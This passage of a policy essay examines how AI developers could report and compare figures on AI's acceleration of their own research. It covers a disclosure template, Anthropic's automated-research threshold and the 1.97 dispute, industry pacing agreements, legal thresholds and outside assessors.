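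### A one-page template

Outside checks work best when a company has made a precise claim. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much of the discussion about "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims about risk. Figures on AI's contribution to research have the same problem, but it is easier to fix because companies already count things like lines of code and agent hours.

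A standard form could accompany every figure that a developer publishes. The last column fills it in for Anthropic's code share of more than 80 percent:

| Field | What the developer writes | Anthropic's code share, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What the figure measures, with the counting rule | Lines of code that Anthropic can trace to Claude |
| Population | Which staff and work it covers | Code merged to production. **Blank:** how much of it is for research |
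| Denominator | What the developer divides by | All lines merged to production, including automatically generated ones |
| Baseline date | The period for comparison, and its value | Before February 2025, low single digits |
| Models used | Which models staff used, including unreleased ones | Claude. **Blank:** which versions, and how much of the code each wrote |
| Method | How the developer collected the data | Automatic tracing, which misses some of Claude's lines |
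| Uncertainty | A range, and the likely direction of any error | Probably too low. **Blank:** by how much |
| Changes since the last report | New rules or scope, with old figures recalculated | **Blank** |
| Assurance | Who checked it, what they could see, and what the developer redacted | **Blank** |

Two fields are blank and three are partly blank. The most important gap for research acceleration is in the population field, because the figure could rise even if AI's share of research code stayed the same. The missing model versions also matter, because if staff got a much better model in mid-May, the month's average would already be out of date when Anthropic published it.

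Anthropic could fill in the uncertainty field with little work. Suppose it can trace 80 percent of lines to Claude. It could pick 200 of the remaining lines at random, each from a different code change, and ask the people who merged them whether Claude wrote them. If Claude wrote 50 of them, it wrote about a quarter of the remaining 20 percent, which brings its share of all lines to about 85 percent. The sampling margin of error would be about one percentage point, though people might misremember who wrote some of the lines.

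If nothing has changed since the last report, the developer should say so, because a blank could also mean that it changed the rule without mentioning it. In a first report, it should state that there is no earlier figure. If nobody outside the company has checked the figure, the developer should write "no outside check" in the assurance field, to distinguish its own count from one that an assessor has repeated.

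The form would show readers how Anthropic's 80 percent and DeepMind's 75 percent differ, for example by stating whether DeepMind's figure covers all of Google, but it wouldn't make the two figures comparable. The companies could then decide whether to publish an extra figure under a shared rule, which would be much less work than replacing the measures they already use internally.

An estimate of how much AI speeds up research needs more explanation than a figure for the share of code written by AI. For example, it should state the assumed pace of progress without AI. METR's assessment of Anthropic would fill in most of the report's fields, but readers can't check METR's guess at how much of the speedup is due to AI. When readers can't check a figure, the assurance field should state which conclusions depend on redacted evidence, and whether a second assessor has seen that evidence and agrees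 with those conclusions.

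## Does governance need figures that compare across firms?

Whether comparable figures matter depends on who is using them and for what. A developer can decide to tighten its security without knowing its competitors' numbers, but a government that wants every developer to stop at the same point has to know when each one has reached it. A rough comparison is enough for purposes such as choosing which company to inspect first.

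### Judging a developer against its own past

If AI agents at one company do research that nobody there can follow, the danger doesn't depend on how much its competitors have automated. The company has to notice that its own situation has changed, and its own records are the best evidence of that. It can use data that it would never share, and it doesn't need competitors to cooperate. A constant bias in how it measures also won't hide the trend.

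Anthropic's threshold for automated research works this way. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company meets the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets it if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline pace. The baseline is the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, or the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher.
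2. Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace means making as much progress in one year as in two years at baseline. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, their combined growth is ninefold, and doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in one year.

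Meeting the threshold mostly affects Anthropic's own actions. The company plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats, to fund ambitious security research, and to get an outside review of its risk reports. None of these plans depends on how fast Google or OpenAI is progressing.

The words "or expects" allow Anthropic to act before the results are available. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already over. A company can get earlier warning from its private forecasts than from any published figure.

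### The dispute over 1.97

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, placed the company below its threshold as of mid-July. By November 10, Anthropic had declared the threshold met. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the August report, and Zinner traces the changes in the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public:

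| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the report | Central estimate just below 2, though a factor above 2 was "plausible" |
| November 2 | Amended prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| November 5 | METR's review of the risk report | One indicator implied a factor of 1.97 |
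| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model did not meet it, but the assessment was "uncertain" |
| November 10 | Prospectus, amended again | Met, because of expected progress |

METR calculated the 1.97 from figures in the private report. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but they leave very different impressions of how close Anthropic was to the threshold. In the example with ninefold growth, 1.97 times the baseline pace gives about 76-fold growth in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. No existing measure, including the one behind METR's later estimate, is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from two.

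Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. In early November, Cotra read the policy alongside METR's newer findings and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

The dispute is a good argument for outside checks, but not for comparison across firms. An outsider's access to the private report helped most, and figures from Google or OpenAI would not have settled any part of the dispute.

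A developer that sets its own threshold can change it. On July 8, a week before the date that the August report covers, Anthropic revised the threshold so that a steady or slowing pace can't meet it, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Suppose a developer used to improve by 10 points a year, would now improve by only 5 without AI, and still improves by 10 with it. AI has doubled its pace, but the developer has not met the revised threshold. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might simply continue, while the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement.

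That distinction is sensible, and Anthropic explained it in a public changelog. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is clarifying a threshold or avoiding it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to modify or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, though he would rather they honored it. He also expects them to take precautions with a model that is obviously risky but technically below the threshold, so he doesn't think the thresholds are meaningless.

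The November determination is even harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic doesn't say in the prospectus which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but couldn't publish them because Anthropic redacted them. Readers know that Anthropic considers the threshold met, but they can't tell whether another developer with the same forecasts would agree.

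### A common limit needs a common meaning

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants limits that would apply to the whole industry. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* describes his proposal as a move from voluntary promises to common requirements that determine when companies can continue scaling. Each developer could check its own models against the limits using its own data, without showing competitors anything, so the proposal seems at first to avoid comparison between firms.

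A limit is only common if the same situation triggers it at every company, and somebody has to compare the companies to check that it does. Suppose developers agreed to stop once a model's pretraining loss fell below 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model in November 2026 had a loss of 0.732, while Anthropic's first Claude model, from 2023, had a loss of 0.313. Because the two companies measure loss differently, the limit would have stopped Anthropic more than three years ago without yet affecting OpenAI.

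A limit relative to each developer's own past pace doesn't require a common unit, but it creates other problems. Rough estimates put Anthropic's earlier pace at about 15 index points a year and Google DeepMind's at about 18. If each were limited to twice its earlier pace, Anthropic could improve by up to 30 points a year and DeepMind by up to 36, so the rule would favor companies that were already moving fast. It also has no clear meaning for a developer founded in 2026, which has never done research without significant help from AI.

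Anthropic's own policy depends on comparison too. An earlier version committed the company to keeping the risk from its models acceptable regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic dropped this because, if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections may set the pace. It now has several commitments that depend on competitors, including these:

- If Anthropic has a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
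- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will at least match their overall reduction of risk, and delay development as needed until it does.

To apply either commitment, Anthropic has to judge whether a competitor's model crosses Anthropic's threshold, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information to do so. Comparing itself with its own past is enough for Anthropic to decide when to improve its logging and security, but not to decide whether it has to pause.

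### Slowing down together

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that investing in safety is no longer enough, because the work of preventing risks needs time to keep up. Amodei expects progress would still seem fast even at the slower pace.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company may prefer that all of them slow down, but each is better off continuing, whatever the others do. Developers are more likely to keep to an agreement if they can see that the others are keeping to it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that when Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June, it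 said the leading labs would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed.

How comparable the figures must be across developers depends on the agreement. If each developer promises to halve its own pace, an assessor only has to check each developer's trend. But a developer that sees such an agreement coming can speed up first to get a higher baseline. Suppose developers A and B both improve by 20 points a year, and B speeds up to 30 just before they sign. After both halve their pace, A improves by 10 points a year and B by 15. A would probably prefer a common ceiling, which requires measuring both developers' progress on one scale.

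In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, considered "pacing" too vague and proposed a two-part definition. First, someone would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Second, if a developer exceeded a threshold, policy would give it a reason to move computing power and staff from that activity to other work, such as new applications of existing AI, safety research, or society's defenses against misuse.

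IFP thinks concrete thresholds could help people who disagree about the future to compromise. Someone who doubts that AI will ever speed up research dramatically gives up little by accepting a limit at a dramatic speedup, since they don't expect anyone to reach it.

IFP also wants any policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies. A threshold could do this if developers' figures aren't comparable. Suppose the threshold is a research acceleration of 2, and two developers each have a true figure of 1.8. If the more cautious one resolves every doubt in favor of a higher number and reports 2.1, while the other reports 1.6, only the cautious one has to move its resources.

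### Laws, inspections and the industry's pace

Laws raise the same issue of fairness. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. If a government sets a legal threshold, a company that crosses it may well argue in court that a competitor with the same practices has not crossed it. The government can answer only if it used the same definition, baseline and standard of evidence for both companies.

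Comparing developers also helps an agency decide which to investigate. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so an agency with a small staff might manage only a few such investigations a year. Without a rough ranking, it is likely to pick whichever company has published the most. The proposed congressional subpoena, for instance, would go to Anthropic, which had already let METR assess it. DeepMind might have just as much to reveal, but no outside report on it exists to prompt a subpoena.

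Finally, governments may want to know how fast the whole industry is moving. Toner and colleagues call automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise". An average over all developers would be a poor warning, because the surprise could come from one company. Suppose three developers' best models score 180, 170 and 160 on the same index. If the leader improves by 30 points a year and the other two by 15, the average pace is 20, but the best AI improves by 30. If instead the developer at 160 improves by 30 and the other two by 15, the average is still 20, but the best AI improves by only 15 points a year until that developer takes the lead, about 16 months later. Governments therefore need to know how good each developer's models are as well as how fast they are improving.

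Outsiders can learn part of this by running the same benchmarks on every public model. But IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August 2026, while Anthropic's own results suggested that its Mythos models had started a new, higher trend. An industry-wide estimate would also have to include every leading developer's internal models, tested the same way.

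### Which side of the line?

For several of these purposes, it is enough to know whether each developer is above or below the same line. An assessor could judge this from different evidence at each company, such as training data at one and interviews at another. Suppose the line is a research acceleration of 2, and the assessor arrives at these ranges:

| Developer | Assessor's range | Judgment |
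|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 to 3.2 | Above the line |
| B | 1.1 to 1.6 | Below the line |
| C | 1.7 to 2.5 | Too close to call |

The assessor can't say exactly how much faster A is than B, but the ranges show that A ranks above B and that A has clearly crossed the threshold while B hasn't. METR's joint pilot with four developers is a precedent for using one assessor in this way.

Coarse judgments fail for developers near the line, such as C in the example or Anthropic in July, so a rule for close cases would help. If "too close to call" counts as above the line, C has to take precautions and has a reason to give the assessor better evidence. If it counts as below, C benefits from keeping poor records. METR's verdict that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold was this kind of judgment, but it triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which takes effect only when the company itself determines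 that it has met the threshold.

Coarse comparisons also need a measure that means the same thing at each firm. If the assessor measured A against its pace in 2024 and B against its pace in 2025, the two judgments would use different thresholds.

### How much comparability each use needs

The table gives the least comparability that would do for each use:

| Use | Least comparability needed | What has to be the same |
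|---|---|---|
| Deciding when to strengthen a developer's own safeguards | None across firms | The developer's own method over time |
| Slowing down in proportion to past pace | Each developer's trend | Rules for choosing the baseline |
| Choosing whom to inspect first | Rough rank | Any large bias in the figures |
| Commitments that depend on competitors | Same side of the line | Meaning of the threshold |
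| A legal threshold for all developers | Same side of the line, with a rule for close cases | Definition, baseline and standard of evidence |
| Slowing down to a common ceiling | Levels | Index, test conditions and treatment of internal models |
| Estimating the industry's total pace | Levels and trends of the leading developers | Index, test conditions and treatment of internal models |

Only the last two uses need levels on a common scale. A developer can compare its figures with its own past ones to decide on its safeguards, and a regulator could do most of its work with coarse comparisons. The hardest case is a slowdown to a common ceiling, where an error of 10 or 20 percent could decide who has to stop. Developers could start with proportional cuts, which are easier to check, and use a baseline period from before the negotiations so that none of them gains by speeding up research during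 the talks.

### What comparison costs

Disclosure can help competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for carrying out Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Helping competitors can also do harm beyond the company's own business. If one company publishes a method and three others use it to double their pace of research, disclosure has worsened the problem it was meant to address.

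However, firms can be compared on their results without disclosing their methods. Competitors who saw a result of "above the line" would learn that a large acceleration is possible, which Anthropic has already announced, but not how to achieve it. The drawback is that the public has to trust the assessor. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

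Companies may also use the figures to boast. Critics already accuse Anthropic of overstating what its systems can do, and a public ranking could encourage developers to compete for the highest number. They could do this by publicizing whichever measure shows the largest speedup. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated a speedup of about 2 times for the company's overall progress. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

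Developers have less reason to boast about a high figure if it brings obligations. Suppose a developer has to improve its security and accept outside review at an acceleration of 2. It then gains less by announcing 2.3, but it might prefer to report 1.97, so the obligations only work if outsiders also check the figure.

A standard could also come too early. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice between February and July 2026 and wrote that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". If a legislature had copied the February version, the law would now contain a definition that Anthropic has since replaced. But waiting is risky too. Anthropic admitted in its November 2 filing that it had identified a significant acceleration only after it happened.

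A legislature could reduce this risk by writing the question into law, such as whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, and letting an agency choose the method for answering it. An agency can revise guidelines in months, while amending a law may take years. IFP recommends that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in AI.

The hardest problem is developers that don't report. If three developers report and a fourth doesn't but is moving fastest, a ranking of the three is misleading, and the companies that cooperated get all the scrutiny. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told Scientific American that he thinks a slowdown is impossible and that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, would never agree to one.

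Voluntary reporting can't fully solve this, but outsiders can learn something about a silent developer. If its public models are a year behind the leader's and improving at an ordinary pace, it is probably not the most urgent case, though its internal models could be further ahead. Governments can require reports from developers in their own countries. For developers abroad, IFP recommends better intelligence on AI development and ways to monitor computing power without the other country's cooperation. Monitoring computing power would show what a developer could do, but not how much AI speeds up its research. An agency could also inspect the developers it knows least about first, so companies would gain less by staying silent.
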